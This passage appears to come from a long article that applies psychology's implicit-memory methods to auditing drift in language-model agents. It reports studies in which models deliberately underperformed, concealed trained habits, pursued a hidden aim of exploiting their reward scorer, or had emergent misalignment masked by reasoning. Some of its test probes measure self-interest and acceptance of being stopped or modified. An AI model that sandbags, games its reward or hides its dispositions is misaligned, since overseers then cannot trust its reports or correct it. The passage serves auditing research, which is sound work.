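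The procedure can also reveal conscious memory in an indirect test. Reingold and Goshen-Gottstein showed people unrelated pairs of words, such as "horse" and "comet", and later gave them "horse" with the stem "com__". People who had made up a sentence linking the two words completed the stem with "comet" more often than when the stem appeared beside a different studied word. People who had copied out the pairs showed the same kind of effect, so the indirect test alone could not distinguish the two cases. Using inclusion and exclusion tests, the researchers found that the effect was mostly conscious after making up sentences but automatic after copying.

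### Are the two influences independent?

The process-dissociation equations assume that A, the probability that a word comes to mind automatically, is the same for words people recollect and words they don't. Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, argued that this is often false. In their experiments, showing words for longer raised R, the probability of recollection, but appeared to lower A. Studying a word for longer seems unlikely to make it come to mind less often, so they suspected that the method was distorting the estimate of A.

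In an invented example, half the words on a list are easy and half are hard. The easy words come to mind automatically 80% of the time and the hard words 20%, so the true average of A is 0.5. After a brief look at the list, people recollect 40% of the easy words and none of the hard ones, so the average of R is 0.2. In the exclusion test, they mistakenly write 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the easy words and 20% of the hard ones, an average of 34%. The formula then gives A = 0.34/0.8 = 0.43, which is below the true average of 0.5.

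After a longer look, people recollect 80% of the easy words and 20% of the hard ones. They now mistakenly write 16% of each kind, R averages 0.5, and the formula gives A = 0.16/0.5 = 0.32. The automatic influence seems to have weakened, although in this example it hasn't changed. The formula goes wrong because the words people fail to recollect are mostly hard words, which rarely come to mind automatically either.

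Jacoby, Toth and Begg (1997), in *In defense of functional independence*, replied that even very high correlations of this kind would probably have trivial effects. This is plausible if the words on a list are fairly similar in difficulty. If the easy and hard words differed by 20 percentage points on each measure instead of 60, with the same averages, the estimate after the longer look would be 0.48, close to the true value of 0.5.

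One possible explanation for the strange results is how people approached the test. The equations assume that people use the word stem to search their memories directly. Some people instead think of any word that fits and then check whether they recognise it from the list. Recollection then depends on the word having come to mind first, so the two influences can't be independent. In later experiments, Jacoby found the expected pattern when conditions encouraged a direct search and the strange one when they encouraged people to think of a word and then check it.

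Careful instructions don't always solve the problem. *Level of processing and the process-dissociation procedure* describes two experiments on how deeply people think about words while studying them, and reports that deeper study lowered A despite the researchers' "best endeavours" to reproduce an earlier result in which it had no effect. This was partly because people who had studied the words deeply made almost no mistakes on the exclusion test. If the exclusion rate is zero, the formula makes A zero, however strong the automatic influence is. Garcia-Marques and Ferreira recommend at least 20 exclusion trials per person, partly to avoid such extreme scores.

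*On the logic of testing the independence assumption in the process-dissociation procedure* (Hirshman, 1998) showed that a constant A, like the one in the attention experiment, does not imply that the two influences are independent, although supporters of the procedure have often taken it as evidence that they are. A is the exclusion rate divided by 1 − R. People with better memories tend to score higher on inclusion and lower on exclusion, which makes both the numerator and the denominator smaller, so A can stay roughly the same whether or not the influences are independent. Hirshman recommended comparing how well models with and without independence fit the data. This requires a richer experiment, because the two test scores from the basic one aren't enough to estimate R, A and the relationship between them.

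The finding that attention doesn't affect automatic memory may also be slightly overstated. Yonelinas (2001) compared three methods of separating recollection from familiarity in recognition tests. In all three, dividing attention mainly harmed recollection but also reduced familiarity somewhat.

### Guessing and caution

People also differ in how willing they are to give a particular answer when they aren't sure. In Jacoby's original version of the procedure, participants read one list of words, heard another, and then took a recognition test. In the inclusion test, they were told to say "yes" to words from either list, and in the exclusion test only to words they had heard. If the stricter exclusion instructions make people more cautious, they will say "yes" less often for reasons unrelated to memory.

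The size of the resulting error can be worked out from a model by Buchner, Erdfelder and Vaterrodt-Plünnecke, which Yonelinas and Jacoby describe. The model adds a probability G that a person who neither recollects a word nor finds it familiar will guess "yes". If F is the probability that the word seems familiar,

inclusion = R + (1 − R)[F + (1 − F)G],

and the exclusion rate is the same without the first R. Suppose R is really 0.3, F is 0.4, and people guess "yes" 30% of the time in the inclusion test but only 10% in the exclusion test. The inclusion rate is then about 0.71 and the exclusion rate 0.32. The original equations would give R as 0.38, even though nobody recollected more than 30% of the words.

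To correct the error, researchers can use how often people say "yes" to new words, which they couldn't have remembered. The correction depends on why people make these mistakes. In Buchner and colleagues' model, the mistakes are random guesses. Yonelinas and Jacoby prefer a model in which new words also feel somewhat familiar, and people say "yes" to any word whose familiarity passes a threshold, which is higher when they are more cautious. This model better fit the results of experiments in which people also rated their confidence, but Yonelinas and Jacoby still advise researchers to avoid differences in caution where possible instead of relying on a correction.

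Some studies of amnesia had found that it impairs only recollection, and others that it impairs familiarity as well. Yonelinas, Kroll and colleagues, in *Recollection and familiarity deficits in amnesia*, attributed the conflict to the use of different models and to differences between patients and healthy people in how often they said "yes" to new words. They concluded that amnesia harms both recollection and familiarity. A patient can therefore show clear priming without intact familiarity.

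### One memory or two?

Many psychologists have taken dissociations as evidence that the brain has separate systems for explicit and implicit memory. Ward, Berry and Shanks (2013) argue in *Age effects on explicit and implicit memory* that one system could produce the same results.

In one model, each item has a single memory strength, f, which is higher on average for studied items. In a recognition test, people say they have seen an item before if f plus some random noise passes a threshold. In an identification test, a higher f helps people name the item faster, but their speed also depends on a separate source of noise, which is usually larger. If ageing weakens f, scores on both tests fall, but the larger noise makes the decline harder to see in the identification test. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that ageing affects only explicit memory.

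Ward, Berry and Shanks compared this single-system model with versions that had more than one memory system, using data from young and older adults, and it performed clearly better. Other evidence also supports the single-system view. In three experiments designed to separate recollection from familiarity, Pratte and Rouder (2012) found that the two rose and fell together, and that a single process explained the results more simply. McBride, Dosher and Gage found no significant difference in how fast people forgot on explicit and implicit versions of fragment completion, although separate systems might be expected to lose information at different rates.

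A single system could even account for people who write a word they are trying to avoid. Their memory of the word might be strong enough to bring it to mind but too weak for them to be sure it was on the list. Indirect tests are still useful, because a person may fail to report a memory for many reasons and an indirect test can still detect its effects. But a dissociation alone can't show that the memory is of a different kind.

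### Why unreliable tests hide real changes

The single-system argument depends heavily on reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than noise. Researchers can estimate it by giving people the same kind of test twice and checking whether those who score high the first time tend to score high again.

*On the reliability of implicit and explicit memory measures* (Buchner and Wippich, 2000) found that stem completion is less reliable than recognition. One reason is that people asked to complete a stem such as "rea" with the first word that comes to mind can use any strategy they like, since "reach" is as good an answer as "reason". In a recognition test, everyone has the same goal, to tell old words from new ones. *Further Evidence for Systematic Reliability Differences between Explicit and Implicit Memory Tests* (Buchner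 and Brandt, 2003) showed that tests based on judgements of fame are also less reliable. The finding that divided attention didn't reduce false fame is therefore less convincing than it first appears.

Low reliability makes a difference between groups look smaller compared with the spread of scores. Under the usual assumptions,

measured difference = true difference × √reliability,

with both differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Suppose an illness lowers memory by half a standard deviation. A test with a reliability of 0.81 would show a difference of 0.45, and one with a reliability of 0.36 a difference of 0.30. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 78 people per group with the better test and 174 with the worse one. With 78 people in each group, the illness would often appear to harm only the kind of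 memory that the better test measures.

### A large test of ageing and memory

In *Aging Predicts Decline in Explicit and Implicit Memory*, Ward, Berry and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid these problems by testing a large group. They recruited 1,072 visitors to the Science Museum in London and analysed data from 1,051 of them, aged 12 to 82.

Participants saw 20 pairs of overlapping drawings of everyday objects, one in magenta and one in cyan. They paid attention to one colour and ignored the other. Some judged whether each object was natural or manufactured, and others judged whether it was angular or rounded. About three minutes later, they saw 80 objects, half of them new. Each object gradually emerged from behind a pattern of lines, and participants pressed a key as soon as they could name it. They then said whether they had seen it before and in which colour. The researchers therefore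 measured priming and recognition for the same object within moments of each other.

They calculated priming as

(time to identify new objects − time to identify old objects) / time to identify new objects.

Dividing by the time for new objects matters because older people generally respond more slowly, so a simple difference in milliseconds could exaggerate their priming. For example, young adults in the natural-or-manufactured group took an average of 2,233 milliseconds to identify new objects and 2,081 to identify old ones they had attended to, so their priming was 152/2,233, or about 7%.

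Both kinds of memory for the attended objects declined with age. Priming fell from about 6.5% in people aged 18 to 24 to about 4% in those aged 65 and over. Recognition fell from 1.26 to about 0.8 on a scale where zero means guessing. These declines are similar in percentage terms, but priming scores varied so much from person to person that the decline in priming was only about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.7 for recognition.

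An ordinary study might compare 30 young adults with 30 older ones. If the museum figures are right, it would detect the decline in recognition about three times in four, but the decline in priming only about one time in three. Many such studies would therefore detect the decline in explicit memory with age but miss the decline in implicit memory. The museum figures are imprecise for the oldest group, which had only 35 people.

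The article doesn't report reliability figures for its two tasks, so readers can't tell exactly how much of the difference comes from noise. Earlier findings conflict on how reliable this type of task is. Buchner and Wippich found that perceptual identification was as reliable as recognition, while Ward, Berry and Shanks reported that a version in which the pictures gradually become clearer was less reliable.

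Ward and colleagues also found no priming for objects that people had seen but failed to recognise. People took an average of 2,361 milliseconds to identify attended objects that they didn't recognise, and 2,364 for new objects that they correctly called new. The researchers see this as further support for a single memory system. The finding is hard to reconcile with a separate store that works without recognition, but it is a null result based on few trials, because people failed to recognise only about a quarter of the attended objects.

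Age had no effect on priming for objects that people had ignored, but these objects produced almost no priming at any age, so there was little for ageing to reduce.

### Drawing conclusions from indirect tests

Researchers need matched controls to attribute a change in performance to an earlier experience. For savings, the control is a new list of equal difficulty, and for stem completion it is the same words given to people who haven't studied them. Comparing groups takes more care, because they may differ in speed or caution as well as memory. The museum study adjusted for speed, and the research on amnesia went wrong partly because it didn't adjust for caution.

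To show that an experience affected one kind of memory and not another, researchers also need two tests that are about equally sensitive. Recall and stem completion differ in their cues, their reliability and the goal they give participants, and any of these differences could explain why only one test shows an effect. Graf, Squire and Mandler made a fairer comparison by using the same stems with different instructions. Ideally, researchers would also measure the reliability of both tests and choose the number of questions in each so that both have the same chance of detecting a change.

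A study that finds no effect is informative only if it had enough statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. Ward, Berry and Shanks show how to report this. To check whether conscious strategies affect their identification test, they told some participants in advance which pictures were old. With 107 participants, the experiment had an 82% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 on their scale. The effect they observed was 0.03, which would take more than 7,000 people to confirm. They could therefore reasonably rule out an effect of 0.28 or more, but not a very small one. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the 0.28 is the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a test would detect with a stated probability.

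## Implicit-memory tests applied to language models

Psychologists can't test the same person with and without an experience, so they have to compare different people or different words. With an AI agent, a developer can save a copy of the model before it learns anything, and an auditor can later ask both versions the same questions. Savings and priming tests therefore carry over well. The process-dissociation procedure is harder to use because it requires a subject who can recollect an experience and deliberately keep it out of an answer, and an agent that learned through its weights may have nothing to recollect. The auditor can also use a direct test, which means asking the model what it has learned.

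### Learning within a single prompt

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on three kinds of implicit learning. Its 300 items are split equally among procedural memory (learning how to do something), priming, and classical conditioning (learning that one event signals another, as Claparède's patient did with handshakes and pins). In each item, the model learns something, works through distracting material, and then gets a task that tests whether it applies what it learned without a reminder. Only the first attempt counts, so a model gets no credit for correcting itself.

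In one procedural task, the model learns an invented operation, a Ω b = 2a + b², from a rule and up to three examples. After 10 to 15 exchanges of misleading material, it has to apply the rule to a new case. In an example of conditioning, a tool fails every time the user asks the agent to "run diagnostics". After two unrelated exchanges, the user asks for diagnostics on a different server. The agent passes if it picks another tool or gives a warning.

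The researchers tested 17 models, and none scored above 66% overall. The table shows the top three, a model with very uneven results, and the weakest.

| Model | Procedural memory | Conditioning | Priming score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3% | 69.7% | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.7% | 67.0% | 49.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 64.0% | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7% | 41.7% | 48.6 | 55.6 |
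| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7% | 35.7% | 44.1 | 43.5 |

Five doctoral students in computer science took the same tests, and all of them scored 100% on all three parts. Their large lead over the models is hard to interpret because the overall score averages percentages of correct answers with a priming score, which is an AI judge's rating of how strongly an earlier theme shows in the model's writing. Every model scored between 42 and 52 on priming. The judge's scale stops at 95, so it is unclear what the students' 100% means on that part. On the other two parts alone, DeepSeek-R1 averages 73%.

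Models were much better at learning a new preference than at holding back a usual behaviour, succeeding on 75.0% of the first kind of task but only 17.6% of the second. For example, they learned to favour a particular directory 72% of the time but dropped jargon only 4% of the time. A model with fixed weights might therefore be slow to infer from complaints that it should stop giving raw-egg warnings, but weight training doesn't depend on the model making that inference.

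Adding a memory system didn't reliably help. The overall score rose by 3.9 points with MemAgent and 2.3 with MemGPT, but fell by 2.1 with MEM1. MEM1 raised its model's conditioning score from 36% to 63% but cut its procedural score from 51% to 27%. When the researchers made the task easier by picking out the key information by hand and storing it in Mem0, Qwen2.5-7B's conditioning score rose to 76%, but its priming score fell from 44 to 30.

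Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *STALE* (2026) tested some newer ones on a related problem, in which later remarks imply that a stored memory is out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2%, and most memory frameworks scored below 10%. Models could often identify the outdated memory when asked about it, yet still accepted a question that assumed it was current. Psychologists look for this kind of dissociation between direct and indirect tests, although here the models did better on the direct test. The tasks in *STALE* are too different from those in ImplicitMemBench to show how newer models would do on the latter.

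The test items may also be easier than real situations. *Keep It InMind* (2026) argues that language models writing benchmark associations tend to choose ones that models make anyway. GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialogues for ImplicitMemBench, though people reviewed them and many of the rules are deliberately arbitrary.

For an auditor, the benchmark's main limit is that the model learns only within a prompt of about 500 tokens (a few hundred words) while its weights stay fixed, so anyone can read what it learned from. The benchmark also counts adaptation as success, so a perfect score would mean the agent picks up habits very readily, whether or not its developer wants them. A poor score isn't reassuring either, because it doesn't show how much the agent would change if its weights were trained.

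### Turning the priming test round

The priming items are the most useful part of the benchmark for auditing because they come in matched pairs. The model reads an evocative paragraph about the deep sea in one run and a dry one about the Dewey Decimal library system in the other. Both runs continue with the same neutral exchange and creative task, such as inventing three code names for a data compression library. If the names suggest dark water only in the first run, the deep-sea paragraph is the likely cause.

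An auditor can keep this design but replace the paragraph with the agent's months of use. The auditor gives the adapted agent and its reference version identical tasks, unrelated to the agent's past work, in fresh conversations. Any consistent difference comes from what the agent learned during those months. Unlike Qin and colleagues, the auditor treats a difference as a possible problem.

Suppose the auditor of the cooking assistant writes 400 household questions that don't involve food, such as how to unblock a drain or paint a ceiling, and counts the replies that mention a safety precaution. In this invented example, the reference version mentions one in 62% of replies and the adapted assistant in 41%. The auditor also trains a third copy on the same number of recipe conversations, but with no complaints in them, and it mentions a precaution in 57%. Recipe training therefore accounts for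 5 of the 21 points, and the complaints for the other 16. With 400 replies from each version, the margin of error on the 16 is about 7 points either way, so what the assistant learned about cooking has almost certainly spread to other subjects.

The auditor in this example already suspected that warnings had changed, and the judge in ImplicitMemBench knows which theme to look for. But an auditor often doesn't know what an agent has learned. One solution is to show a judge pairs of replies, without saying which version of the agent wrote which, and ask for any pattern that separates them. The auditor then checks the pattern on new tasks, because two finite sets of replies will always differ in some way by chance.

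A judge may also respond to a model's style and overlook its conduct. Qin and colleagues found that models with stronger priming effects broke more of the task's other rules (correlation 0.63), and concluded that the models were imitating the paragraph's style more than absorbing its ideas. Counting a specific act, such as mentioning a precaution, mostly avoids this problem.

### Relearning what training seemed to remove

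Savings appear in neural networks too. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained a network on ten visual tasks, one after another, and returned to the old tasks each time a new one was added. The more often the network had been trained on a task, the less retraining it needed to recover that task.

More recent evidence comes from machine unlearning, which is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut a model's score on the targeted material from 78.9 to 0. Retraining restored the score to 78.2, but clever prompts, examples in the context and storing the weights at lower precision did not restore it. An auditor who only questioned this model would have concluded that the material was gone.

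However, retraining on the forgotten material might simply teach it again. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) provides better evidence that a trace remained. The researchers made a model unlearn a set of news articles, then trained it on general chat data that was unlikely to contain them. This training raised its score for knowledge of the articles from 40.2 to 58.1. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that topic similarity plays only a limited part in this kind of recovery, and its title describes syntax as the hidden driver. An agent that keeps learning from its users could therefore regain an unwanted lesson that had been removed, even through conversations about something else.

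To find out what a model retains, researchers need controls like those used with people. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a small Qwen model invented facts, for example that Myrorak's element is zoridium. One copy of the model learned this fact, a control copy saw the two names in separate sentences, and a third copy learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which partly displaced the old ones. Zhou then taught all three the correct fact again.

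The model typically needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates to learn a completely new fact. The copy that had learned the fact before needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the control, a reduction equal to about 18% of the updates needed for a new fact. The copy with the wrong answer had no detectable advantage over the control, so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain the reduction. The first copy had a head start because it hadn't fully forgotten the fact, but its advantage remained after adjusting for this. The results cover one small model and three training runs.

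Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect for dispositions. They trained models to give safe answers, reversed this with further training until the models scored about the same as before, and then repeated the safety training. The models trained longest in the first round became safe again fastest. The same happened with positive or negative sentiment and with emergent misalignment, so a model that has become misaligned and recovered may become misaligned again more quickly. The researchers advise developers not to "audit alignment by behavior alone."

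But other experiments show that the speed of retraining can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but this effect largely disappeared when the researchers matched the good and bad examples for length. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put models through five rounds of harmful and corrective training. With most datasets, both kinds of training had less effect in later rounds, and the models settled into a stable state. Simple savings would instead have made each round quicker.

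### A savings test for a repaired agent

Suppose the developer of the cooking assistant finds that it has stopped warning people about bleach, and trains it until it gives warnings as often as the reference version does. An auditor can then no longer tell the two apart by asking ordinary questions. To look for a remaining trace of the change, the auditor trains copies of both on the same set of complaints and counts the updates until each gives warnings less than half the time. The test should also include a copy of the reference version that has had the same amount of ordinary training and the same repair, but no training on the complaints before the test.

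| Copy | Updates until warnings fall below half |
|---|---|
| Reference version, never adapted | 50 |
| Same amount of training and same repair, but no complaints | 44 |
| Repaired assistant | 33 |

Compared with the reference version, the repaired assistant saves (50 − 33)/50 = 34%. Some of this saving is unrelated to the complaints, because the copy that never saw them also learned faster than the reference version. Compared with that copy, the saving is (44 − 33)/44 = 25%. The auditor should repeat the test with different random seeds and, following *An Emergent Mirage*, check that the complaints don't also teach something superficial, such as shorter replies.

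A reliable saving would show that the earlier complaints changed the weights in a way that makes the same behaviour easier to teach again. It wouldn't show that the assistant has the bad disposition now, or that it would ever act on it without further training. But this assistant will keep learning from its users, so the developer should expect that it will take fewer complaints to produce the behaviour next time. Finding no saving would be weaker evidence, especially if the behaviour takes only a few updates to teach, as Zhou's facts did. The auditor also has to know which behaviour to teach again.

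### Asking the model what it learned

Asking a model about its behaviour takes much less compute than retraining it, and sometimes works surprisingly well. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that models could describe behaviour they had acquired through fine-tuning, even though no training example described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three of the same tasks in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to choose gambles over safe rewards, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word. They then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

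With a very small adapter, the gambling model described its tendency correctly in every test answer and the coding model did so in 85%. For the word game, the figures were 66% for one word and 56% for another. The internal change behind the gambling model's answers had little effect on reports about code, so the models don't seem to have a general ability to inspect themselves. Training a model to prefer risk might also make it more likely to choose the word "risk". Its report would then be another effect of the training, though an auditor could still learn something by comparing it with the reference version's answer.

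Self-reports can also track broader changes in behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. The models became more harmful and rated themselves as more harmful. Across 15 versions, including the originals and realigned ones, the correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79.

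The self-reports were least reliable after the researchers retrained the trivia models on correct answers. The models' average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models and may be partly due to the scoring, which used the most harmful of ten replies to each question. Even so, an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have approved models that still gave harmful answers.

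Models do much worse when they have to predict where they will misbehave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to estimate their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer in each of many subjects when a user disagreed. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. Across the evaluations, the correlation between predictions and behaviour averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about themselves did just as well, at 0.28.

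Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' answers mostly reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. These findings don't necessarily contradict Vaugrante and colleagues, who compared versions of a model that differed enormously. A model may be able to report that it has become harmful but not identify which situations trigger the harmful behaviour. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed that behaviour, so the reports partly described an earlier version of the model.

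Drift in a working agent would usually be a side effect, and asking models directly about how they have changed has failed most clearly on changes of this kind. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 adapters that developers had shared online, most of them trained for ordinary purposes. They measured how each adapter changed the model's responses to harmful requests, then asked the model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither. On a held-out set, models based on Qwen3-14B were right 13% of the time and those based on Gemma 3 12B were right 29% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

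Researchers can train models to report their own habits more accurately. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained known habits into hundreds of models, then trained a single adapter that makes such a model describe its own habit. Qwen3 models of every size named the habit less than 10% of the time without the adapter, but adding it let the 14-billion-parameter model do so 77% of the time for new habits of familiar kinds. The adapter also worked on models trained not to disclose their habits. An AI investigator that used the adapter and had ten guesses per model identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

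Yoshida and colleagues trained similar adapters to report side effects. On new models, their best version got the direction of change right 73% of the time for Qwen and 61% for Gemma. When the kind of harmful request was also new, accuracy fell to 56% and 52%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48% and 51%, so the adapter barely helped for Gemma.

These adapters also produce false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues tested theirs on two models that deliberately underperformed. With the adapter attached, 33% of those models' responses reported this kind of behaviour, but so did 16% of responses from models that didn't deliberately underperform. An auditor should therefore attach the same adapter to the reference version and compare the two versions' reports. The reports can also be incomplete. One model in the study had 52 known habits, all serving a hidden aim of exploiting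 the system that scored its answers. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never reported the aim.

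## Measuring drift by comparing an agent with its earlier version

An agent's own account of what it has learned is often incomplete, so an auditor also needs to compare its behaviour with that of a saved earlier copy. Suppose the earlier copy refused 91% of a set of dangerous requests and the current agent refuses 88%. The agent may have become less careful, but replies vary by chance, and the earlier copy might also have scored 88% if tested again. To interpret the difference, the auditor needs to know how much an unchanged model's score varies between tests.

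Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this variation and then tested how well the same questions detect drift of known strength. The study adapts Kaplan's earlier "Calibrated Instrument", a method for checking whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse.

### How small a change a test can detect

The questions cover three traits. Thirty test self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down opportunities to gain more resources, access or influence than its task requires. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Kaplan calls these 60 questions stems and uses six paraphrases of each, which makes 180 probes per trait. The last 35 questions are harmful requests from HarmBench, without paraphrases. A second language model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and hedged replies count as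 not aligned. Drift is the difference between two versions' shares of aligned replies, in percentage points.

A model that asks for extra server access in reply to one wording will probably do so in reply to another, so six paraphrases provide much less evidence than six separate questions. Kaplan therefore treats the stem as the unit of evidence and estimates uncertainty by recalculating each result 10,000 times from random selections of whole stems.

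Every version answers every probe twice. Both sets of answers come from the same unchanged model, so the true difference is zero and comparing them is a null test. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40, as expected with a 5% error rate. On a test of this size, a fall from 91% to 88% could easily be due to chance.

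Most of this noise came from the models' randomness. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so an auditor who wants more precision should ask more questions before trying to improve the classifier. The classifier's mistakes also tend to cancel out if it makes the same ones with both versions, but not if the agent has learned a new style that the classifier misclassifies.

The precision of a comparison depends on its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. Kaplan defines

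minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true drift were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall short about half the time. If the true drift were 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of detecting it would rise to 80%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stems, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems.

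With 30 stems, the self-interest test could detect a drift as small as about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave aligned answers, and 6.5 to 11 points in models with more varied answers. For the test with 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Studies that report very low rates of bad behaviour need far more data. Telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and thousands of replies to the same eight questions don't count as independent.

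An overall score can also hide drift in individual traits. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, harmful training changed the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan chose the two traits for the main study because they had changed most in this run, and wrote new question stems for them so that any chance effect of the original questions wouldn't carry over.

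### Drift that reasoning kept out of the answers

To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan trained LoRA adapters for two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, some subtly harmful and the rest correct. The dose is the share of harmful answers. Qwen can reason step by step before it replies, which a developer can switch off, while Llama always replies directly. The table compares each trained version with one trained only on correct answers.

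| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in self-interest score, Qwen with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| The same, Qwen with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| The same, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Internal reading for power-seeking, Qwen (share of its full shift) | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

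At a dose of 75%, an auditor who tested Qwen with reasoning on would have found a change of 1.2 points, well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. On 240 medical questions that weren't in the training data, the 75% version gave harmful advice in 2% of its answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

In the first result, with reasoning on, the 90% confidence interval for the drift lay within about 3 points of zero. The test was therefore sensitive enough to rule out a large change in those answers, though not a change in the weights. Reporting this limit is much more useful than saying only that the test found no drift.

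The internal readings measure how far a model's activations have moved along directions associated with particular traits. Kaplan took them with reasoning switched off. They rose with the dose, apart from a negligible dip at the lowest dose measured, and so showed a change that didn't show in the answers the model gave after reasoning. But training Qwen on correct advice alone shifted its power-seeking reading without making its behaviour less aligned, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice. Readings from two training runs that differed only in their random seed could also differ by about 20% of the full shift. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from one updated model's reading alone whether the model had become worse.

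A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In another experiment, Kaplan limited the reasoning to a fixed number of tokens. At a dose of 75%, self-interest drift was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of it, a limit that often stopped the reasoning mid-thought. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated empty sentence left about 15 points of drift, compared with 22.9 without reasoning in the same experiment. The effect of filler is uncertain, because the difference from no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

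At a dose of 75%, the classifier judged 94.8% of the reasoning and 95.1% of the answers to be aligned, so the model didn't seem to be planning something bad and then disguising it. Kaplan suggests instead that the training mainly changed how the model replies directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning gives the original safety training a chance to take effect.

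The first explanation matters for agents that learn from use. Reward-based training often covers an agent's reasoning as well as its answers, so it might change both. Switching reasoning off might then reveal little, though Kaplan didn't test this.

Llama drifted in much the same way as Qwen did without reasoning. Training on risky financial advice had a similar effect to training on bad medical advice, lowering Llama's self-interest score by 41 points. When Qwen was only shown 100 harmful medical exchanges in its context, its self-interest score stayed within a point of its score after 100 correct exchanges, although it more often ran out of tokens while reasoning.

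The models are small, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan caused the drift on purpose. Most doses had only one training run, and some of the comparisons with reasoning on involved different servers, which could shift a score by up to 3 points. Months of mixed feedback from real users would probably produce smaller and more scattered changes. But an auditor should test an agent with reasoning both on and off, because a developer who tests it with reasoning on and later switches reasoning off to save money is using an untested configuration.

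### Are answers without reasoning an indirect test?

The tests of Qwen were indirect in the psychologists' sense whether reasoning was on or off, because none of the self-interest questions mentioned the medical training. With reasoning off, the model can work out less before replying, which is a little like asking people to complete a word with the first thing that comes to mind.

Testing the same weights showed a change with reasoning off but almost none with reasoning on, which is a dissociation. In people, dissociations often arise because one test is less reliable than the other. That can't explain this result, because the test with reasoning on could detect smaller changes than the test with reasoning off.

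A ceiling effect could explain part of the gap. With reasoning on, the version trained on correct advice already gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time, which left little room for differences to show. Comparing odds, the number of aligned answers for each answer that isn't aligned, is one way to allow for this. Without reasoning, the 75% dose cut the odds from about 7.2 to 1.35, a factor of 5.3. With reasoning on, cutting the odds by the same factor would have lowered the 96.6% by about 12 points. The measured fall was 1.2 points, so most of the concealment remains after this adjustment.

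The process-dissociation equations can't split Qwen's behaviour into an automatic influence and conscious control here. They require an exclusion condition, and Kaplan didn't tell Qwen in either setting to keep what it had learned out of its answers. Subtracting 1.2 from 30.4 gives 29.2, but this isn't an estimate of R, the probability of recollection, because the model could have given aligned answers without recollecting anything about its medical training. Even the repeated dots, which contain no recollection, may have removed some of the drift.

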